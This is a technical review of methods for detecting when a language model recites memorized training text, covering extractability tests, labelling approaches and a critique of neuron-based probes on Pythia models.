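# Detecting recitation of memorized text from language model hidden states and attention patterns

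## What recitation is and which internal signals can reveal it

Recitation, which some researchers call regurgitation, happens when a language model reproduces a passage from its training data word for word. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Most of the output is new text, but occasionally the model reproduces part of an existing document, and nothing in the output marks that part as copied.

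The MIT licence, a short notice included with much open-source software, begins "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge". *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) reports that Pythia-70M, given the opening words, reproduces the preamble almost verbatim. Pythia is a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public text collection. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave part of an Apache licence notice to four larger models, the GPT-Neo family of 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and all four produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

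After the invented text "On Monday Odile fed one heron, on Tuesday she fed two herons, on Wednesday she fed three", a capable model will put nearly all its probability on "herons", much as it does on "granted" after "Permission is hereby". The two probabilities alone don't show which prediction depends on a stored text. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, raises this objection to detectors that rely on low loss. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and common phrases and regular patterns also push it towards zero. Internal detection rests on the hope that the model produces the two predictions in different ways, and that the difference is visible inside the model while it runs.

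### One token through a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer treats every token in roughly the same way. Suppose that "hereby" in the licence is a single token. The model first replaces it with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers (six in Pythia-70M), and each layer adds two things to it. With a normalisation step left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two additions as

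h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

A token's **hidden state** at a given layer is its vector after that layer. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the hidden state equals the original vector plus the contributions of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and a detector can read it after any layer.

The attention step moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. For "hereby", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position up to and including "hereby". The score for each position is the dot product of the two vectors, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive **attention weights** that sum to one. If a head puts 0.7 on "Permission", 0.2 on "is" and 0.1 on "hereby", most of what it adds to the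 hidden state comes from "Permission".

Every head in every layer therefore produces a triangular table with 64 rows for a 64-token passage. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) condense these tables layer by layer and feed them to an image-classification neural network. Some patterns are visible to the eye, such as the vertical bar produced by a line break and the diagonal lines produced by a passage that nearly repeats itself.

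The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and shrinks the result back to the original length. The numbers in the long middle list are the **MLP neurons**, which a detector can also read. In Pythia 1B, Slonski found a neuron in layer 10 whose value is low during the opening of the Gettysburg Address and higher during a less famous speech. But single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain, which is a reason to combine many numbers instead of relying on one.

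The output layer converts the last layer's hidden state for "hereby" into next-token probabilities. If "granted" is the most probable token and the model picks it, the model adds "granted" to the text and processes it through the same layers. Applying the output layer to an intermediate hidden state shows which next token ranks highest at that layer.

All of these quantities also exist for the prompt's tokens. The model processes the whole prompt before it generates its first new token, so a detector could in principle flag recitation before it starts.

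### Recitation and extractability

To test whether a model can recite a passage, researchers split it into a prefix (the opening tokens) and a suffix (the tokens that follow). Carlini and colleagues call a string *s* **extractable** with *k* tokens of context if *s* directly follows some *k*-token string *p* in the training data, and the model produces *s* when given *p* and always choosing the most likely next token. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is" is "555-6789", the number is extractable with four tokens of context, counting each word as a token.

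Much of the work on Pythia sets both lengths to 32 tokens and uses the term "32-extractable" for such passages. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts a public list of almost 1.9 million of them for the 12-billion-parameter model.

Extractability is a property of a passage under a particular test, whereas recitation is an event in an output. The test can miss passages that the model is able to recite, partly because the prefix may be too short. On a sample that Carlini and colleagues deliberately filled with duplicated text, a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. The test is also strict, since a single wrong comma in the suffix counts as failure. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) still uses 32-extractability on Pythia but questions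 whether so strict a test gives a robust definition. Labelling recitation requires deciding how close a match must be and which texts to compare the output with.

### What recitation is easily confused with

**Membership in the training data.** A passage is a member if the model saw it in training, and membership inference is the task of determining whether it did. Models cannot recite most members. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that corpus. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 0.74% of cases.

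Memorization in the wider sense lies between the two. Cooper and colleagues and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) both describe it, loosely, as the model giving a specific training sequence unusually high probability. A model can memorize far more of a text in this sense than it is likely to recite. Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than it gave any passage of the author's own prose in a later book, published after the model's training ended. Yet only 12.3% of the novel could be expected to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A perfect detector of stored text would therefore give a different result from a perfect detector of text about to be recited for more than half of the book.

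**Copying from the prompt.** A model can repeat a poem pasted into its prompt whether or not the poem was in its training data. When Cooper and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones, it succeeded equally often on both.

Copying text from earlier in the context is a separate process from recitation, and it depends on attention. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, gave GPT-2 short stories in which a character writes down a list of nouns and later reads it again. They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability. For ten arbitrary nouns, surprisal on the second reading fell to 2% of its first value. It fell only to 58% if the same nouns returned in a different order, and stayed at 96% if the nouns were new. They then scrambled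 the parts of the attention layers that compute queries and keys. With lists of related nouns, surprisal on the second reading was 90% of the first, compared with 3% in the intact model. Copying thus produces exact text and very confident predictions without a memorized passage, and a detector trained without examples of it may well mistake it for recitation. Slonski trained a separate probe for repetition.

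Recalling a fact differs from recitation, which reproduces fixed wording. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has also drawn on its training, but it could state the same fact in many other ways. A detector that responded to every recalled fact would flag most correct answers. The two also seem to differ inside the model. Relying on earlier experiments, Dentan and colleagues write that a single fact may be encoded at one point in the model, while a memorized paragraph has no such single encoding and depends on many trigger tokens spread through the text.

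**Completing a predictable pattern** is the hardest case to separate from recitation, because it passes the extractability test. The list that Prashanth and colleagues use includes a number sequence starting "181 182 183 184", which a model could continue perfectly without having seen it. Carlini and colleagues estimated how common such cases are by testing GPT-2, which did not train on the Pile, on passages from the Pile. It completed about 6% of them, largely number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40%.

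Short suffixes make it harder to tell recitation from ordinary prediction. With suffixes of only 10 tokens, OLMo 2 32B appeared to recite 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data, but the same test had a false-positive rate of 1.84% on comparable passages from articles dated after the training cutoff. About a quarter of the apparent recitation could therefore be ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, the false-positive rate drops to 0.04%. There are also several kinds of extractable passages, and a detector that works on one kind may fail on another.

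### Probes and error rates

A **probe** is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input while the model stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. For example, if the hidden state has two numbers, 3 and −1, the weights are 0.5 and 1, and the threshold is zero, then the total is 0.5 and the probe classifies the text as memorized. Training the probe means finding weights that put memorized texts above the threshold and matched controls below it. A matched control is a text of the same kind, style and length that the model has not memorized. For the MIT licence, Rupa and Andy wrote a control that begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions".

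Researchers usually summarize a detector's quality with the **AUC**, the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. Ten memorized passages and ten controls make 100 pairs. If the memorized passage scores higher in 90 of them, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

Anyone who runs a detector has to choose one threshold, and the **true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate** measures how well the detector performs there. For example, if a threshold flags 1 of 100 controls and 60 of 100 memorized passages, the true-positive rate is 60% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The AUC does not describe performance at a single threshold, so two detectors with the same AUC can differ widely on this measure.

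### Why detection matters

Copyright is the most visible reason to detect recitation. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes a procedure that extracted 95.8% of one book, near-verbatim, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although most attempts on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. Privacy is another reason, since earlier attacks on language models recovered phone numbers and other personal information. Recitation also makes benchmarks less reliable. If a test question and its answer were both in the training data, the model may simply recite the answer, and Slonski warns that the score then overstates the model's ability to reason.

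Those book extractions were deliberate. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. The study tested OLMo 3 32B and two 7-billion-parameter models, none tuned for chat, and checked every output against the full training corpus. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4 to 0.9% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the share rose to between 9.0 and 13.6%. With no prompt, it reached 41.4% for OLMo 3, mostly code and coding exercises.

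Recitation is rare with everyday prompts, so a detector needs a very low false-positive rate. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 outputs contain recitation, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 45 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. More than two-thirds of its alarms are false, even though the same detector would score well on a balanced test set.

Searching the training corpus, as Barmina and colleagues did, is more exact than any probe. But it requires the complete training data, which most developers do not release, and indexing OLMo 3's corpus took 60,000 to 70,000 CPU-hours. An internal detector needs labelled examples for training, but after that it needs only the running model.

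Training a model not to recite has a drawback too, because it can suppress quotation that users want. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer paraphrases to memorized text. The share of book excerpts that it largely reproduced fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, but its success at quoting well-known books and poems on request fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. A variant for a chat model, with an instruction that switches recitation on or off, kept most of the ability to quote. A detector would at least allow case-by-case decisions, so that a model could still recite the Gettysburg Address when someone asks for it.

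How well an internal signal can reveal recitation depends on whether it reflects memorization itself or something that accompanies it, such as familiar legal wording. It also depends on how reliable the signal is on kinds of text absent from the detector's training, and how it compares with plain output probabilities. For prevention, it also matters whether the signal appears early enough for someone to act before the recited words reach the reader.

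## Deciding which text counts as memorized

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples it trains on. If the "memorized" group consists of famous speeches and the other group of blog posts, a probe can do well just by telling speeches from blog posts. A detector's accuracy therefore means little unless we know how its builders sorted the text. They can use several methods, each of which mislabels some text. They can test whether the model recites a passage, check how confidently the model predicts it, search the training corpus for it, plant it in the corpus themselves, or compare the model with another that never saw it.

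### Extraction tests

The public list of 32-extractable passages for Pythia is a convenient source of positive examples. According to Prashanth and colleagues, it contains every such passage in the Pile, and its compilers checked each one against the training data. Each listed passage was therefore in the training data, and the model reproduced it at least once.

A model that reproduces a sequence once may not do so again. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that 10–20% of the sequences sampled from a list of memorized sequences failed the same test when the researchers reran it. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

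The negative examples are even less certain than the positive ones, because they include passages the model reproduces almost exactly and passages it would have recited if prompted differently. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 produced the first 799 digits of pi when given the prompt "pi is 3.14159". A less descriptive prompt yielded fewer digits, even with an elaborate search over continuations.

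Some positive examples are doubtful for a different reason: the suffix may be likely after almost any prefix. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, make the point with Bayes' rule. For a prefix *p* and a suffix *s*,

P(s | p) = P(p | s) · P(s) / P(p)

The probability of a suffix s given a prefix p, P(s | p), can be high simply because s is likely after many prefixes. A model may continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name. Tiwari and colleagues estimate the suffix's overall probability, P(s), by averaging its probability over many random prefixes from the training data, and they require the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) to be large as well. With the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55–90% of the sequences that an extraction test would label memorized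 failed this requirement. About 40% of the sequences in a public extraction challenge also failed it, although each of those occurs only once in the training data.

The ratio doesn't remove every predictable passage. "185 186 187" is very unlikely after a random prefix but very likely after "181 182 183 184", so a number sequence passes easily.

### Screening by confidence

A quicker method is to collect texts that a model has probably memorized and keep those it predicts well. Slonski gathered Bible passages, nursery rhymes, licences and similar material, and kept 100 samples for which Pythia 1B predicted the correct tokens with very high confidence. Each sample had a matched control. Hand labelling then produced a set of 10,000 tokens, half of them memorized.

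These labels are circular if the aim is to show that a detector picks up more than the model's confidence. Suppose the builders of a test set kept only the memorized tokens with a probability above 0.95, and all the controls fall below that threshold. The rule "above 0.95 means memorized" then scores 100%, the same as a detector that recognises stored text, so the test can't be used to tell them apart.

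Two kinds of example could show whether a detector responds to memorization or only to the model's confidence. One is text that the model predicts confidently without having stored it, such as the repeated word "herons" in an invented counting story. The other is a stored passage that the model predicts with low confidence. Screening removes these low-confidence passages from the positives, and controls chosen for their style may include few that the model predicts confidently. A fair test would add controls that the model predicts as confidently as the memorized text.

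Slonski's next step introduced a second circularity. One MLP neuron in layer 10 separated the hand-labelled groups well, so Slonski used it to label a much larger collection of about 400 million tokens. A run of at least ten tokens on the "memorized" side of the neuron's threshold counted as memorized. This produced a million tokens of each class, and probes trained on them matched the labels 99.9% of the time on held-out tokens. That figure measures how well a probe can predict the neuron. Slonski also set aside the sequences that the neuron marked as memorized even though their average loss exceeded 2. The neuron and the model's confidence conflict in these cases, so they would have been among the most informative to examine.

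### Searching the corpus

When the training corpus is public, researchers can search it for a passage. They usually count the passage as part of the training data if it shares a long enough *n*-gram, a run of *n* consecutive tokens, with some document. Llama 3's developers, for instance, used runs of 8 tokens to check benchmarks for contamination. A match shows only that the text was in the training data, not that the model memorized it. The absence of a match might seem to be safer evidence that the text was not memorized, since a model can hardly recite text it was never trained on.

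Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model can complete a sequence word for word when that exact sequence is not in its training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half each model could complete exactly from the first. The 1.6-billion-parameter model had 151,598 such sequences. For each model, they then deleted every exact occurrence of its sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

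This happened mostly because the filter missed near-duplicates. The researchers searched the corpus for a random few of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of each one. A much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a target, cut the share to about 1%. The sequences that survived this filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, rather than famous quotations.

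A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave an even higher figure. The researchers took 1,000 sequences that a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B could complete, many of them from licences and other boilerplate, and removed all exact copies from the training data for a new run. The resulting model completed more than 60% of the sequences.

Labels based on exact overlap of *n* tokens can miss memorized text or include text that isn't memorized. Suppose a model outputs a well-known quotation that appears in the corpus only with slightly different punctuation. An exact search finds nothing, so the passage goes into the negative group. If a probe responds to it, the evaluation counts a false alarm, even though the model is reciting in the ordinary sense. A shorter *n* catches the variants, but at five tokens nearly every English paragraph matches something in a large corpus.

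No value in between is safe either. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on corrupted copies of texts published too recently for the models to have seen. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the original texts verbatim, even though about half of the tokens in the copies had been replaced by random ones.

Counts of how often a text occurs have the same problem. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inspected the 6% of recited sequences that seemed rarest in the training data of Pythia 6.9B. They classed 54% as filled-in templates, 21% as variants in spacing, punctuation or wording, 17% as repetitions or number patterns, and 8% as combinations of frequent patterns. Either string matching had undercounted the text, or a checkpoint saved before the text appeared in training could already produce it.

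### Planted text

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by inserting the text themselves. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) trained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair learned from the same web corpus, but one model's copy also contained planted book passages, biographies and test questions. Each text was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before planting the texts, the researchers removed matching documents from the web corpus. The texts assigned zero copies are unusually good controls because they differ from the planted texts only by chance.

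Researchers need to screen natural text before planting it, because the rest of the corpus may already contain it. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) scored excerpts from old books with a model trained only on web text and discarded those the model seemed to have learned already. It divided the rest into 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts, balanced for predictability, and planted them between 1 and 128 times.

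Random strings avoid that problem. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) appended random tokens to children's stories and repeated them 128 times, but warned that such strings may not represent the documents that language models usually memorize. A probe trained on such strings could learn to detect random text rather than memorization.

A model may also fail to memorize a planted text. After Huang and colleagues showed Pythia 6.9B a new passage once, in a batch of 128, it could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of the passage at any point afterwards, compared with about 5 when the passage's tokens were shuffled. Text that Wei and colleagues planted only in the first quarter of training was no longer memorized at the end. Researchers therefore still have to measure the model's output to decide which planted texts it has memorized, and different measures give different results. In the 8-billion-parameter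 model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies had a significantly lower loss than unplanted ones, but a difference in exact reproduction appeared only at 16 copies.

Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, audited this disagreement on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. (A canary is a planted string, and "probe" here means a measure of the output, not a classifier on activations.) Each string contained a secret of 16 hexadecimal characters after some fixed introductory text. After planting the strings, the researchers trained the model further on data that did not contain them, and then checked whether it still remembered. They used the average loss over the first 20 tokens, the average loss over the secret alone, and exact recall when the model always chose the likeliest token. Three cases stood out:

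| Strings and further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, secret only | Exact recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text strings; locating items on a screen | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 100% → 88% |
| Text strings; refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% → 100% |
| Partly learned image strings; locating items on a screen | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% → 0% |

In the top row, the 20-token average did not detect the forgetting because the damage fell on the last token of the secret, outside the window. In the middle row, the average indicated forgetting where there was none, because about 99% of the change came from the introductory text. In the bottom row, it indicated that the model was recovering the secret, but the model could not recite the secret at all, and the loss on the full secret went up.

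The changes in loss are tiny, and Fan and colleagues picked the cases afterwards from 34 conditions on one model, so the audit doesn't show how often such conflicts occur. It is still a reason to score the secret separately from the text that introduces it. If a builder labels the whole planted string as memorized, a token-level probe also learns to flag the introductory text.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the text

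Planting cannot label the text that a model memorized on its own. For that, the most principled approach is to ask how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a document's counterfactual memorization as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

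Accuracy here is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly given the preceding text. If models trained on the document get 90% right and models trained without it get 40%, the score is the difference, 0.5. The invented heron story would score close to zero, because any capable model continues it correctly.

To estimate the score, the researchers trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, using a random quarter of about two million documents for each model. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300. A news report written entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Two near-identical notices about stock options, which differed mainly in company names and figures, scored about 0.04.

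That last result helps in finding rare private text but hurts in finding recitation. Removing one document that contains the MIT licence leaves thousands of other copies, so models trained with and without that document predict the licence equally well. The licence therefore scores near zero even though the model recites it. Removing all copies could fix this, but Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how many variants a filter misses.

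The other obstacle is compute, because retraining a large production model for every passage of interest is infeasible. Tiwari and colleagues used the counterfactual score to check their ratio, which takes less compute, and had to train a separate 124-million-parameter model for each of 50 passages. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71.

### Excess likelihood

A cheaper comparison uses one existing model as a stand-in for the model that never saw the text. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compute it token by token. For the token x_t at position *t*, the excess likelihood is

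ω_t = log p_target(x_t | preceding tokens) − log p_ref(x_t | preceding tokens)

The target is the model under study. The reference model should be able to model the language and subject matter but have had less exposure to the passage. It can be an earlier checkpoint of the target or a separately trained model, as long as it splits the text into the same tokens as the target.

In the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", the target might give one digit of the number a probability of 0.9 while the reference gives it 0.01. The digit's excess likelihood would then be ln(0.9/0.01) = ln 90, or about 4.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the target gives the word "is" 0.98 and the reference gives it 0.97, its excess likelihood is only about 0.01 nats. Ranking the two tokens by the target's probability alone would wrongly put "is" above the digit.

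Zhang, Shang and Li validated excess likelihood on planted strings, using pairs of models trained with and without them. It identified the tenth of positions where training on the string had most improved the prediction, with an AUC of 0.99. In a harder test, scores from a pair of Pythia 2.8B models predicted the corresponding positions measured independently in Pythia 6.9B with an AUC of 0.95. The target model's plain confidence had an AUC of 0.48, no better than chance.

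These are strong results for locating the effect of exposure, but the predicted labels are differences between models with and without exposure to the string. For finding positions where including the string changed the model's top choice, the AUCs were 0.83 and 0.81. Ordinary Pile text provides evidence closer to recitation: positions with a positive signal were 7.7 times as likely as the others to fall within a 20-token verbatim reproduction.

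How well exposed text can be identified depends on the reference model. In a small test, reference models that had not seen the planted text separated exposed from unexposed sequences perfectly, while a copy of the target model with added noise reached an AUC of only 0.58. As the reference model's exposure to the passages increased, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.49.

The signal is also uneven across positions. In twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive excess. But a rule that labels every position with positive excess as memorized would have flagged between 47% and 94% of all positions.

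Zhang, Shang and Li warn that even a large value at one token may reflect legitimate learning rather than memorization. In their work on Pythia 2.8B, the reference is a checkpoint from step 2,000 and the target is one from step 143,000. The target had learned many more facts by then, so a correctly recalled capital city could score as high as a digit of Alice's phone number. They treat high-signal tokens only as candidates, and they evaluate the steering method built on those tokens by checking whether the model still reproduces whole passages.

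## Probes that label tokens from hidden activations

Slonski's December 2024 study of Pythia 1B is an early and detailed attempt to determine, token by token, whether a model is drawing on memorized text. The probes matched 99.9% of their labels, which came from a single neuron. It is unclear how much of that figure reflects memorization, and Slonski's later stress tests are more informative.

### Finding the neurons

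Slonski first looked for single neurons that take different values on memorized and other text, using the 100 confidently predicted samples, their matched controls and the 10,000 hand-labelled tokens. Slonski labelled only the stretches of each sample that the model had memorized. When the tokenizer split a word, as it might split "giraffe" into "gira" and "ffe", Slonski counted only the last piece, because completing a word is a different task from predicting the next one. Each sample contributed at most 100 tokens, so that one long text such as the US Constitution couldn't dominate.

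Slonski recorded the activations on these tokens and ranked them by **Cohen's d**, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD_pooled

SD_pooled = √( [(n₁ − 1)·SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)·SD₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

M, SD and n are each group's average, standard deviation and number of tokens. Suppose a neuron averages −4 on memorized tokens and 0 on the others, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Then d is −2, where the minus sign shows only that memorized tokens have the lower average.

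Slonski treats a d of 1 or more as effective separation, which is a low standard for a detector. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies only 69% of tokens correctly at a d of 1, and reaching 99% requires a d of about 4.7.

Many activations met the threshold, especially in later layers, and the share was highest among MLP neurons. The best neuron in layer 10 distinguished memorized from non-memorized text with 99% accuracy. Slonski gives the example of neuron 6181 in the same layer, where activations below about −1.3 indicate memorized text.

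The 99% figure is probably somewhat too high. Slonski picked the neuron from about 131,000 MLP neurons in Pythia 1B (8,192 in each of 16 layers) and appears to have measured its accuracy on the same tokens used to pick it. Those 10,000 tokens also come from only about 200 texts. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so they provide much less independent evidence than 10,000 unrelated tokens would.

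### From one neuron to a probe

A single neuron has other weaknesses as a detector. Slonski notes that its value may not track how strongly the model has memorized a token, and that it may also respond to other things. In neuron 5422 of layer 11, for instance, the word "the" forms a separate cluster from both the memorized tokens and the other tokens. Similar clusters appear in other neurons for "an", "to" and "for". A probe can correct for these effects by combining many activations, but it needs far more labelled tokens than one person can produce by hand.

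Slonski therefore labelled tokens using the activation of neuron 1857, also in layer 10, which gave the most reliable results in manual and automated tests. The tests included repetitions, recalled facts and predictable patterns, all labelled as not memorized, to rule out neurons that respond to confidence in general. Slonski then used the neuron to label the two million tokens, which came from SlimPajama, a cleaned public training corpus, with its code removed.

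Slonski trained two kinds of probe on them. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the vector of activations, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A two-layer probe first computes a list of such weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero (an operation called ReLU), and then combines the list in the same way:

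p = σ(v · ReLU(Wh + c) + b)

With the extra layer, the meaning of one activation can depend on another. For example, a two-layer probe could treat a low value of some neuron as a sign of memorization for most words, but a high value as the sign for "the". A linear probe has to give the neuron the same weight in both cases.

### What the 99.9% measures

Probe accuracy on held-out tokens was very high by layer 3 and close to 100% in later layers. But the held-out labels also came from neuron 1857, whose output isn't hard to reproduce. An MLP neuron first computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, as a linear probe does, so a probe near layer 10 could succeed by learning roughly the neuron's own weights.

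The test also left out difficult tokens. Slonski kept only long runs on one side of the threshold, which excluded passages where the neuron's value wavers. A real detector would have to handle those passages.

At layer 3 the neuron's value hasn't been computed yet, so it can't explain the probe's high accuracy there. Slonski suggests that the probe may instead exploit a difference in sources, since the memorized tokens come largely from books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the others can come from anywhere. Slonski's scores on speeches, where both groups are the same kind of text, support this suspicion. Over the first 20 usable tokens, the layer-3 probe gave memorized speeches an average of 79.9 out of 100 and new speeches 32.3, so it distinguished them, but far from cleanly. By layer 9 the averages were 99.8 and 0.2.

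To deal with the difference in sources, Slonski also tested the probes on a curated set in which memorized and non-memorized samples came from the same kinds of text. Accuracy stayed near 100%. That would be strong evidence if the samples were new, but Slonski doesn't say that they were. They may overlap with the small collection used in the neuron search, since the study's introduction calls that collection a "curated and diverse dataset" and the test set fits the same description.

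If the passages used to test the probe are the same as those used to choose the labelling neuron, or overlap heavily with them, a high score is almost guaranteed. Suppose that on the hand-labelled tokens, the neuron is correct 99% of the time and the probe agrees with it 99.9% of the time. The probe must then be correct on at least 98.9% of the tokens, whatever property of the text it responds to. An independent test would use passages that were not used to choose the neuron.

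Even an independent set of speeches and licences would cover only part of what Pythia memorizes. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, sampled up to 300,000 training sequences from each domain of the Pile and kept those whose next 32 tokens the model could reproduce. For Pythia 1B, 75.1% of the kept sequences were strictly structured text such as code or mathematical expressions, and only 5.5% were free prose. These shares depend on sampling the domains equally. Still, Slonski removed code before training, so the 99.9% figure does not cover a large part of the text that this model can recite.

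### Changing the text before a speech

In the stress tests, Slonski placed different material in front of speeches and recorded the average probe score over the first 20 usable tokens of each speech, on a scale from 0 (not memorized) to 100 (memorized).

| Speech | Text placed before it | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | None | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| New | "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 58.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
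| New | Five new speeches | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| New | Five memorized speeches | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| Memorized | None | 82.6 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Memorized | Five new speeches | 80.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Memorized | Five rewrites of it with synonyms | 12.4 | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| Memorized | Five exact copies of it | 15.2 | 37.6 | 40.8 |

Putting five memorized speeches before a new speech raised the new speech's layer-9 score from 0.2 to 52. Prompt length can't explain the increase, since putting five new speeches there instead had almost no effect. The model's predictions for the new speech stayed largely the same, so the probe's score rose without any recitation. Attention may carry information from the memorized speeches into the hidden states of the new one. The score typically fell back to zero after the first 20 tokens.

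If someone pastes several famous speeches into a prompt and asks for an original one in the same style, a detector could wrongly flag the opening of the answer as memorized. Reading activations from layer 15 instead of layer 9 would reduce the effect but not remove it.

Short descriptions mostly affected the early layers. The sentence about the Bible raised the score to 85.9 in layer 0, but little of that increase remained by the final layers. "Here is a random text" produced lower scores in the early layers than "Here is a text". These results suggest the early probes respond to what kind of text seems likely to follow, while the later ones depend more on the speech itself.

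Memorized speeches were harder to disguise. Attributing a speech to the wrong source barely changed the results, with a layer-15 score of 98.9 and a loss of 0.14. Putting the speech in the middle of an unrelated book lowered the score only to 89.9, although the loss rose from 0.15 to 0.66, meaning that the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 86% to 52%.

Slonski also inserted a full stop after every word. This made the model's predictions much worse, but the probe still classified the text as memorized. With a full stop after every tenth word, the model predicted nearly every word correctly except the one right after each full stop. In a phrase ending "tears and blood", for example, a full stop before the last word cut the probability of "blood" from 100% to 50%, with the other 50% going to "sweat". The probe can therefore give a high score to a passage that the model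 cannot currently recite, which is useful for finding stored text but causes errors in predicting recitation.

### Competition between memorization and repetition

The score of a memorized speech fell much further when other versions of it came first. Synonym rewrites cut the layer-15 score from 98.6 to 47.2 and raised the loss from 0.15 to 0.92, which corresponds to a typical next-token probability of about 40%. A rewrite and the memorized text can continue with different words. For example, if the prompt contains "Eighty-seven years ago our ancestors" and the model later reaches "Four score and seven years ago our", the memorized next word is "fathers", but copying from the prompt would give "ancestors".

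Slonski also trained a separate probe for repetition, using the same method, and its scores rose as the memorization scores fell. Synonym rewrites raised the repetition score in layer 5 from 0 to 86.8. Exact copies raised the repetition score to 100 from layer 3 onwards, while the memorization score in layer 15 fell to 40.8. Slonski describes this as a tug-of-war that repetition tends to win, but isn't certain that the two mechanisms compete.

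The rise in loss is good evidence that the rewrites interfere with recitation, because it doesn't depend on either probe. The fall in the memorization score is weaker evidence. Slonski labelled repetitions as not memorized when selecting the neuron that the probe learned from, so the probe may give repeated text a low score even when the stored passage still contributes to the prediction. With exact copies, the stored passage and the earlier text in the context lead to the same word, so the output doesn't show whether memorization still plays a part, and Slonski leaves that question open.

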